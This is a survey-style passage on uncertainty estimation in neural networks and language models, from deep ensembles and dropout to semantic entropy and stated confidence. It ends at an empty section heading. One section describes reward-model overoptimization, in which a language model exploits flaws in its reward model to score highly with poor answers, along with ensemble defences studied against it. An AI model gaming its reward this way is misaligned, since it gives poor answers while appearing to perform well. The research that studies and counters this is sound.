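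$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x).$$

Ensemble members all fit the same training labels, so they tend to agree on familiar inputs. Nothing forces them to agree on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement there indicates uncertainty.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended ensembles of five networks. On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2% and a log score of 0.959. Five networks reduced these to 19.1% and 0.809, and ten reduced them to 18.7% and 0.789, so five networks gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement in log score that ten did. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common practice with decision trees, made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks benefit from seeing them all.

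The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, where a good classifier should always be unsure. As they added networks to the ensemble, its uncertainty about the letters rose. But the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

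### Switching off random units

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. During training, the network sets a random selection of its units to zero for each example, so it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed keeping dropout on at prediction time. Monte Carlo dropout, as the method is called, runs the same input through the network many times, with different units dropped each time. The average of the runs is the prediction, and the variation between them measures uncertainty. The method works on any network already trained with dropout, and the runs can be done in parallel.

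Gal and Ghahramani also offered a theoretical justification. In Bayesian statistics, the ideal prediction averages over every possible setting of the parameters, weighted by how plausible the data make each one. No one can compute this average for a large network. They proved that ordinary dropout training minimizes the KL divergence between the distribution over parameters that dropout produces and the ideal distribution for a related statistical model, the deep Gaussian process. Each run with dropout therefore uses parameters sampled from an approximation to that ideal distribution.

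In one test, a network trained on carbon dioxide readings from Hawaii had to extrapolate far beyond the data. With dropout off, it confidently predicted an implausible value. The prediction was still implausible with dropout on, but it varied widely enough between runs for a user to see that it was uncertain.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that Monte Carlo dropout approximates Bayesian inference. They argued that any sensible approximation to the true posterior has to depend on the training data, yet developers often fix the dropout rate in advance. They found it more plausible to see Monte Carlo dropout as an ensemble whose members share parameters. In their tests, it did worse than an ensemble of separately trained networks, and after training on digits it remained highly confident about some images of letters.

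### Splitting entropy into two parts

The entropy of a forecast with probabilities $p(y)$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y),$$

in units called nats. It is zero for a certain forecast and highest when all answers are equally likely. An ensemble's total entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The first part is the average entropy of the members' forecasts. The second is their disagreement, which equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. This is how much one would learn about the answer, on average, from knowing which member produced the forecast. The table applies the formula to two-member ensembles on a two-option question.

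| First member | Second member | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two ensembles both predict 50/50 overall. In the first, the two networks assign fairly high probability to opposite answers, and more training data should resolve the disagreement. In the second, both networks predict 50/50, which is correct for an event like a coin toss. Researchers therefore usually treat disagreement between networks as epistemic uncertainty and the networks' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

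Treating disagreement between ensemble members as epistemic uncertainty, and the remaining entropy as aleatoric, fails when all the members lack the same fact, such as a birthday that never appears in the training text. Ideal networks would all spread their probability evenly over the 365 dates, so total entropy would be 5.9 nats and disagreement would be zero. The uncertainty would then count as purely aleatoric, although one more training sentence stating the birthday would remove it.

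Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are especially hard to tell apart in language models. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) classifies a model's uncertainty about the square root of 123,456,789 as aleatoric, because the model's architecture may prevent it from ever learning the answer. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) classifies uncertainty about the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2 as epistemic, because more training data would fix it.

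### Performance on unfamiliar data

Temperature scaling could calibrate a classifier with one fitted number, on data like its training set. The case for training several networks rested on how well they handled data unlike the training set. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the main methods on images, text and online advertising. For the image tests, they distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity.

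Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. On the photographs, ten-member ensembles degraded least, followed by Monte Carlo dropout. Temperature scaling had a low ECE on undistorted images, but its ECE rose steeply as distortion increased. On the advertising data, where the researchers simulated change by replacing categories at random, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than no correction.

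Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles did better only because they had more parameters. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy distortion, so size alone did not explain the advantage. Ensembles of five again gave most of the benefit seen with ensembles of up to 50.

The ranking had exceptions. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each parameter, performed best on heavily distorted handwritten digits, but the researchers struggled to make it work on larger problems. On the advertising data, Monte Carlo dropout overtook ensembles in Brier score once more than 60% of the categories had been replaced.

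The text experiment was closest to later work on language models. A small network learned to sort messages from ten newsgroups and then received messages from ten others. Only the ensemble consistently had higher entropy on the unfamiliar messages, which made it the best at withholding doubtful answers. The evidence for ensembles was strong by 2019, so something other than weak evidence explains why they did not carry over.

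### Cost and missing dropout

A deep ensemble of five language models needs five pretraining runs, and each answer takes five times the computation. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) call this nonviable for current models in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*. In a systematic review, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) judge that deep ensembles cannot scale to language models and that Monte Carlo dropout can be applied only to certain layers. Shorinwa and colleagues cover both methods in their background on deep learning, but they don't name any of their four classes of language model methods after either one.

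A developer who can afford several models could instead spend the money on one larger model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared the two choices at equal total size or equal training cost. Most ensembles of two or three models predicted text less well than the single larger model. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, and the fitted trends imply that ensembles would eventually do better. So far, though, developers have had little reason to choose an ensemble for accuracy.

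Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra pretraining runs, but it relies on a model trained with dropout, and developers often pretrain language models with little or none. Google, for example, pretrained its 2022 model PaLM without dropout and used it for most fine-tuning. A model trained on each passage about once has little opportunity to overfit, so it has less need for dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani's proof applies to networks trained with dropout. Researchers can still switch off units in a model trained without dropout, which Shorinwa and colleagues call dropout injection. But the model wasn't trained to work with units missing, so some of the variation in its output may come from impairing the model rather than from uncertainty about the answer. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial services don't have.

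### Ensembles that share one pretrained model

An ensemble takes less compute if its members are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the copies small by freezing each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adding a correction, so the model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few parameters. Balabanov and Linander built a five-member LoRA ensemble from Mistral 7B, with 3.4 million trainable parameters per member, about 0.05% of the model's total.

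They tested it on multiple-choice questions, including CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday reasoning. On that dataset, individual copies of the model began to overfit after a couple of passes through the data. Their accuracy hardly fell, but they became more confident in their wrong answers, which raised log loss. Averaging the predictions of five copies greatly reduced this rise, because the copies had become confident in different answers.

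On the social science and technical parts of MMLU, five copies did no better than one. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, which the copies overfitted before learning much that was generally useful.

Balabanov and Linander also gave the technical questions to the ensemble they had trained on CommonsenseQA. Many of its wrong answers had high total entropy but low disagreement, so the copies were unsure in the same way. They take this as a sign that the questions were hard for the architecture. Gaps that the copies inherited from their shared pretraining could also explain it.

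Work on reward models had already pointed to that problem. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model. They hoped to reduce the number of human labels they needed by collecting them only where the members disagreed, but this worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members was only weakly correlated with its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

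Reward-model ensembles have had more success against overoptimization, in which a language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model and gets high scores for poor answers. For example, five reward models might give one answer scores of 8, 8, 7, 8 and 1, and another answer 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6.4 against 5.8. But the score of 1 may be a sign that the other four models share a flaw, so a cautious developer who goes by the lowest score would choose the second answer.

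In their 2023 paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues tested this rule and another that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment. When the system generated many answers and kept the one with the best score, both rules practically eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

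Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023. They compared ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalized better, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. But neither kind eliminated the exploitation, because some flaws appeared in every member. If all five models overrate an answer, no way of combining their scores will reveal the error.

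Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement shared training removes. They trained small models that process text one byte at a time. Some of these were fully independent, while others were copies that split from a common run partway through and then saw the remaining data in different orders. If the copies share a fraction $f$ of their training, the proportion of disagreement lost is about

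$$0.857\, f^{0.445}.$$

Models that share the first tenth of training disagree 31% less than independent models, and those that share the first half disagree 63% less. The latest split tested came after 62.5% of training, where the formula gives a reduction of about 70%. LoRA copies made at the same point disagreed a quarter to half as much as ordinary copies. Together, these figures suggest that a LoRA pair keeps only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models.

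Developers usually fine-tune after pretraining has finished, which should leave even less disagreement between ensemble members, though learning a new task could add some. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried rewarding members for disagreeing. The members did disagree more, but each one became worse at predicting text, which largely cancelled the benefit.

### Does disagreement vanish in large models?

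As models grow, they might disagree less, even if they share only their training data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes this as an "epistemic uncertainty collapse", starting from a comparison of one ensemble with another.

Suppose that 24 networks answer a two-option question, and half predict 90/10 while the other half predict 10/90. Their disagreement is 0.368 nats, as in the table. If they are split into two groups of twelve, each with six of each kind, both groups predict 50/50 on average, so the disagreement between the groups is zero. Grouping adds no information to the networks, but their disagreement is now within the groups, where comparing group averages cannot detect it. Random groups behave the same way once they are large enough, because their averages converge.

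Kirsch demonstrated the effect by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups. As the groups grew from one network each to twelve, they disagreed less with one another on unfamiliar images. Their disagreement also became a slightly worse way to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

A further claim is that a single large network averages over many internal parts and so behaves like an ensemble. Comparing large networks would then be like comparing ensembles, which would hide most of the real uncertainty. Kirsch found some support for this in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less with each other at about the same accuracy. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network, and these disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks.

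Kirsch presents hidden averaging as a hypothesis, and other explanations could fit the same results. The collapse in disagreement was also less harmful than it sounds. When wide networks trained on digits were shown pictures of clothing, they disagreed less than narrow networks did, but their disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better. Detection depends on unfamiliar inputs causing more disagreement than familiar ones, which can still happen when disagreement falls for both. The main experiments used vision models and toy problems, so they don't show what happens in language models.

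Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure disagreement by how far the log loss of the combined prediction falls below the members' average loss. Suppose the correct answer is A, and two models give it 90% and 10%. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, an average of 1.204. The combined forecast gives A 50%, for a loss of 0.693. Comparing the two models reveals the difference, 0.511, but not the 0.693 that remains after their forecasts are combined. If both models had given A 50%, comparing them would have revealed none of their error.

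They applied this measure to next-token prediction, using 72 comparisons of public models and their own byte-level models. Disagreement fell in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model family. A tenfold increase in size therefore removes between 17% and 37% of the disagreement, which is too slow a decline to call a "collapse".

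The invisible part of the loss, which disagreement between models doesn't reveal, fell faster than the visible part. In one family of models, trained on a collection of web text called C4, a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by 31% and the invisible part by 42%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for a growing share of the loss they could still remove. The size of that share is uncertain because no one knows exactly how much of the loss is impossible for any model to remove. Under some estimates, the share grows only slightly.

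The study also tested whether disagreement between models is informative about individual predictions, using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. Among the larger public models, disagreement was better than a single model's entropy at identifying the passages where the models had the most room to improve. Ensembles of separately pretrained language models would therefore still provide useful information, and developers have gone without them mainly because of the cost.

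### Many answers from one model

Sampling needs only one trained model. The user asks it the same question several times at a temperature above zero and compares the answers, which differ because the model picks its tokens at random.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Google researchers improved accuracy by having a model reason through each problem many times and taking the most common final answer. They also noticed that larger majorities were more often right, so the size of the majority could serve as a measure of confidence. This kind of confidence is also well calibrated in base models that answer without reasoning first.

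Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers, but free text requires a way to recognize that two sentences make the same claim. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, handles this in four steps:

1. The model generates several answers to the question.
2. A second model takes pairs of answers and judges whether each implies the other.
3. Answers that imply each other go into one group.
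4. The entropy formula is applied to the groups' probabilities.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which year a minor poet died. Six answers give 1871 in various wordings, three give 1874 and one gives 1868. Counting each answer equally, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats.}$$

If all ten sentences are worded differently, their ordinary entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. If they also all give the answer 1871, their ordinary entropy is still 2.30 nats, but their semantic entropy is zero.

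Semantic entropy also carries more information than the majority's share of the answers. Splits of 6/4 and 6/1/1/1/1 both give the top answer 60%, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23, because the other four answers all differ in the second split. However, the grouping step can exaggerate the uncertainty by separating compatible answers. A strict two-way test puts "1871" and "the early 1870s" in different groups because the first implies the second but not the reverse.

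Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong better than comparable measures. In a later *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). They also introduced a version that counts answers instead of using token probabilities, for services that hide those probabilities. To check a longer text, they split it into separate claims and generated questions that each claim would answer.

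Later results are mixed. Semantic entropy did little better than chance in Huang and colleagues' tests of post-trained models, though their sampling settings may partly explain this. It also requires more computation, because every question needs several answers and a round of comparisons. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues reduced that computation by training a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state, so that one answer is enough.

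Semantic entropy descends directly from the older methods. Yarin Gal, who developed Monte Carlo dropout with Ghahramani, co-wrote both Kuhn and colleagues' paper and the one in *Nature*. The entropy formula is the same, with groups of answers that share a meaning in place of classes. As with dropout, the user runs one network repeatedly and treats variation in its output as a sign of uncertainty. However, dropout changes the network on every run, while sampling keeps the network fixed and varies only which likely tokens it outputs.

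### What one model cannot reveal

Because the network stays the same from sample to sample, sampling can only recover probabilities the model already has. Moore and colleagues point out that with enough samples, the share of each answer converges to the probability the model assigns to it. For a one-letter answer, sampling is a slow and noisy way to estimate a number the model computes anyway. If the model gives an answer a probability of 60%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Sampling is worthwhile for open questions mainly because it combines the probabilities of the many wordings of each claim.

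Sampling measures the entropy of one member and leaves out the disagreement term in the entropy formula. A user who has only the first of the earlier two networks, which predict 90/10 and 10/90, would measure 0.325 nats of uncertainty, while the pair's average prediction has 0.693. Ten samples would all give the same answer about 35% of the time, and the user would see no sign that an equally good network would give the other answer more probability.

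Sampling can still detect missing knowledge when a model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated, its average entropy equals the uncertainty no model could remove plus the uncertainty due to what this model has not learned. In the birthday example, an ideal base model would give a different date almost every time, so a few samples would reveal the missing knowledge, whereas an ensemble of such models would show no disagreement.

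Checking whether samples agree fails when the model is confidently wrong, and post-training makes confident errors more common. Huang and colleagues found that such a model often repeats its error when asked again, so a user who treats agreement as confirmation would accept many false answers.

Varied answers are also hard to interpret. Abbasli and colleagues note that variation can come from an unclear prompt, random token selection or a question with several valid answers. If a user asks when "the war" ended and receives three different years, the model may have learned all the dates, and its answers may vary only because the user didn't specify which war. A second, independently trained model could help identify gaps in what the first one learned, because it would often fill them differently. It would help less with a false claim that appears throughout the training text, since both models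 would probably have learned it.

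## How reliable is the confidence a model states in words?

Verbalized confidence has no counterpart in image classifiers, and users can ask for it without sampling many answers. It usually carries some information about whether the answer is right, but it tends to be too high on hard questions, and it changes with the wording of the request.

### From hedging chatbots to P(IK)

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, studied hedging in BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk. It gave confident answers to 1,062 of 3,793 trivia questions, and only 13.7% of those answers were right. The researchers trained a small network, the calibrator, to predict from the chatbot's internal activations whether an answer was right. They also fine-tuned the chatbot to rewrite its answers in a confident or doubtful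 tone, depending on a marker in its input. When the calibrator gave an answer a probability below 0.375 of being right, they used the doubtful marker, and the chatbot would write something like "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard."

The share of confident answers that were right rose to 38.9%. But the chatbot now sounded confident only 72 times, so the number of confident correct answers fell from about 145 to 28. A separate network, rather than the chatbot itself, assessed the answers and determined how confident they should sound.

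In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write how confident it was in its answers. They had it answer about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction, and measured its accuracy on each type. If it got 19% of one type right, the training text for every question of that type ended with "Confidence: 19%". After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-3 wrote its confidence on new types of question.

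One test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The written confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the answer's token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant forecast. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, worse than token probabilities at 0.104 and about the same as the constant. (A second set of scores in the paper, 0.290 and 0.127, is less favourable on the first test and more favourable on the second.)

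Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used two methods that are closer to a classifier. One of them, the P(True) prompt, gives the question and a proposed answer, asks "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The probability the model assigns to option A is its confidence. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped considerably on short-answer questions, and less on code and worked mathematics.

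P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. The researchers added a value head, a small extra output layer that produces one number, and read it at the last token of the question. To create training labels, they sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, the question appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They trained the head and the whole model with the log score. They also tried having the model write its confidence in words, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but saw no major gains in early experiments and kept the head.

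After training on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It was also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, mostly too low. It rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question or a hint for a mathematics problem, although its training had included neither.

All three papers took their metrics from calibration research, but their purpose came from elsewhere. Mielke and colleagues used ECE and the log score as Guo and colleagues had defined them, Lin and colleagues used the Brier score and a binned calibration error, and Kadavath and colleagues added AUROC. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally, and they present stated probabilities as one part of that. Kadavath and colleagues say at the start that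 they would eventually like to train honest AI systems, and that such systems must first recognize what they do and don't know. Mielke and colleagues drew a related aim from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be truthful, which they applied to what a chatbot knows.

### Two findings from 2023

By 2023 the most widely used models were chatbots trained with RLHF, and their developers often hid the token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five of these chatbots for a guess and the probability that it was right. The table gives ECEs for ChatGPT on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

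| Confidence signal | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Same, after temperature scaling | 0.097 | 0.180 | 0.317 |
| Stated probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Same, after temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.084 | 0.256 |

The stated probability had a lower ECE than sample agreement on all three sets, before and after temperature scaling. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, but Claude 1's stated probabilities before scaling were worse than sample agreement on SciQ and slightly worse on TruthfulQA.

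Tian and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from ten samples because the commercial services did not provide them. Their result therefore shows an advantage for verbalized confidence over sampling-based confidence, although people often summarize it as an advantage over token probabilities. The advantage was mainly in calibration. On SciQ, the area under ChatGPT's accuracy-coverage curve was 0.744 for stated probabilities and 0.752 for sample agreement, so neither was clearly better for deciding which answers to withhold.

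Xiong, Hu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion the same year in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on commonsense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, ethics and professional knowledge. Stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was much lower. Methods that use a model's internal probabilities had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, but the gap was small (0.605 versus 0.522).

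Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose a chatbot gives the same answer in all ten samples, states 90% confidence, and is right on 70% of such questions. Its stated confidence is 20 points too high, as Xiong and colleagues would emphasize. Its sample agreement, at 100%, is 30 points too high, so Tian and colleagues would be right to report that the stated confidence is better calibrated.

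The choice of questions also matters, because a model that always states about 90% confidence looks well calibrated only on questions easy enough for it to get about 90% right. Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's stated probabilities were severely miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, far more so than on TriviaQA.

Later work with actual token probabilities reversed the ranking on multiple-choice questions. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in seven languages. The probabilities of the option letters were best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedging phrases and, last, written percentages. Some models stated less than 25% confidence in their choice among four options, which is too low if they had picked the likeliest one. On open questions,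 hedging phrases (ECE 0.490) did better than the average token probability (ECE 0.537), but neither was usable.

### Hard tests and easy tests

Psychologists have long studied the hard-easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for it in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, after publicly registering their analysis plan. Across six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

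That nine-point average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, and when judging whether supplied answers were fabricated. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all except the smallest model were underconfident. A test with more hard questions would have produced a larger average gap.

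These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, that varies only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. With a margin of one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

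The true probability therefore rose by 82.4 points between the hardest and easiest versions, while stated confidence rose by only 46.3, or 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. If stated confidence $c$ follows a straight line $c = k + b\,a$, where $a$ is accuracy, then overconfidence is

$$c - a = k - (1-b)\,a.$$

When $b$ is below 1, overconfidence falls as questions get easier. A line through the two LifeEval results has a slope of $b = 0.56$ and crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%.

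A model can show this pattern without a general bias towards overconfidence. If it couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones and always stated its average accuracy, it would be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

Models differed widely in how much they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. The researchers measured how quickly overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence keeps pace with difficulty and about 1 means it doesn't respond. The average was 0.168 for five reasoning models and 0.732 for six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, and its stated confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with the margin. On LifeEval, the average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models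 and 0.150 for the chat models, although the reasoning models' guesses were only slightly better. The reasoning models were also newer and mostly larger, which may explain some of the difference. In addition, a model that remembers the life tables can calculate the right probability, which it can't do for most questions.

This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' results on reasoning models. However, smaller reasoning models still rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and most wrong answers also had high confidence. Even after the researchers trained one of the models with a reward for calibration, its confidence barely changed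 with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### The scale and the prompt

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks ask for confidence with a single prompt. This assumes the wording makes no difference, but Tian and colleagues' results show how much it can matter. The table gives ChatGPT's results on SciQ for six ways of asking. The last column is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, where higher is better.

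| Request | ECE | Accuracy-coverage area |
|---|---|---|
| One guess with a probability | 0.234 | 0.744 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.132 | 0.766 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.065 | 0.763 |
| One guess, then a probability in a follow-up | 0.340 | 0.677 |
| A phrase, converted using a survey of people | 0.166 | 0.703 |
| A phrase, converted using measured accuracy | 0.064 | 0.674 |

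ECE varied fivefold with the wording, for the same chatbot on the same question set. Among the methods that need no labelled answers, asking for several guesses helped most, perhaps because the model has to divide probability among them. Psychologists have found that considering other answers also reduces overconfidence in people. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve changed much less, so the wording mainly shifted the stated confidence levels and did little to improve the ranking of answers.

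The phrases came from a fixed list, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". In one version, the researchers gave each phrase the probability that 123 people had assigned to it in a survey. In the other, they gave each phrase ChatGPT's accuracy on held-out questions where it chose that phrase. The second version amounts to histogram binning with phrases as the bins. Its success on SciQ suggests ChatGPT used the phrases fairly consistently but not with their usual meanings.

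Studies disagree on whether models express confidence more reliably in words or in numbers. Tian and colleagues found numbers as good or better, Lin and colleagues found little difference after fine-tuning, and Terranova and colleagues found phrases better calibrated than percentages. The studies used different models and different rules for converting phrases to numbers.

Xiong and colleagues tested other prompting methods. One asks the model for its confidence in each step of a solution and multiplies these values, so 95% confidence in each of five steps gives 77% overall. Another asks about the answer in a new conversation, on the theory that people spot others' mistakes more easily than their own. Suitable prompts reduced ECE substantially, but none was consistently best, and separating right answers from wrong ones remained difficult.

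The form of the question also affects conclusions about how post-training changes calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who asked about all four options in turn, found that post-training made written percentages worse calibrated. Terranova and colleagues, who asked only about the model's chosen answer, found that it made them better calibrated, which they attribute to post-trained models' greater skill at following the requested format.

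### A report of an internal state, or an imitation?

Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a model is reporting its own uncertainty. Imitating people and reporting its own uncertainty would lead a model to state different confidence levels when it finds different things hard than they do, as GPT-3 did with arithmetic.

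Models tend to state confidence in the 80s and 90s, in multiples of five, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that they are imitating the way people talk. In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test, 91.4% of the chat models' stated confidences were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. But rounding affects only how a model expresses a judgment. A person who says "about 80%" may still be reporting real doubt.

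Lin and colleagues' experiment is evidence that a model can do more than imitate how people express confidence. When they replaced "lowest", "low" and the other confidence words with the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", the fine-tuned model did very slightly better. It can't have learned from human writing that "sam" means a particular level of confidence. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which suggests the relevant information was already in the model.

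The model might instead have learned which questions are hard for anyone. Lin and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple formula that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On questions with several correct answers, the formula had a Brier score of 0.297, almost the same as the model's 0.290, but it did clearly worse on multiplication and division, at 0.177 against 0.127. In the earlier chatbot study, Mielke and colleagues found that a separate language model reading only the text predicted the chatbot's errors about as well as the calibrator that read its activations. Much of what looks like self-knowledge could therefore be knowledge of which questions are difficult.

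Kadavath and colleagues addressed the same problem by comparing two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes better than it predicted the other's. This is direct evidence of self-knowledge, but the effect was small.

Other researchers estimate confidence from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict something such as whether the answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes had lower calibration error than stated confidence in all three domains tested. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes a similar result for a model that forecasts events. The model's stated probability was overconfident, but a probe recovered well-calibrated confidence starting at the end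 of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

Such comparisons favour the probe, because researchers fit it to labelled answers but do not fit the model's stated confidence to them. A probe's lower ECE is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless researchers also recalibrate the stated confidence, for example with Platt scaling, or the probe is also better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

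*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines where a model's stated confidence comes from. The researchers altered activations at particular positions and tracked where information about confidence appeared. Their results suggest that the model computes its confidence early, stores it, and retrieves it when writing the number. Token probabilities didn't fully explain the stored signal. These findings are the best evidence that stated confidence reflects an internal state and is more than a habit of phrasing.

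An internal state can still be a poor guide to accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted two probes to the activations of the base model Qwen2.5 7B. One explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence, and the other explained 55% of the variation in accuracy. The probes pointed in perpendicular directions, so a change in activations that raises stated confidence need not change the signal for accuracy. Base models have had no training in reporting confidence, so the two signals may be less separate in chatbots.

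Results for the post-trained Gemma 3 27B fall in between. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. The paper calls both measures "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. But the same activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so even a perfect report of the internal signal would have been a modest guide to whether this model was correct.

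### How people read stated confidence

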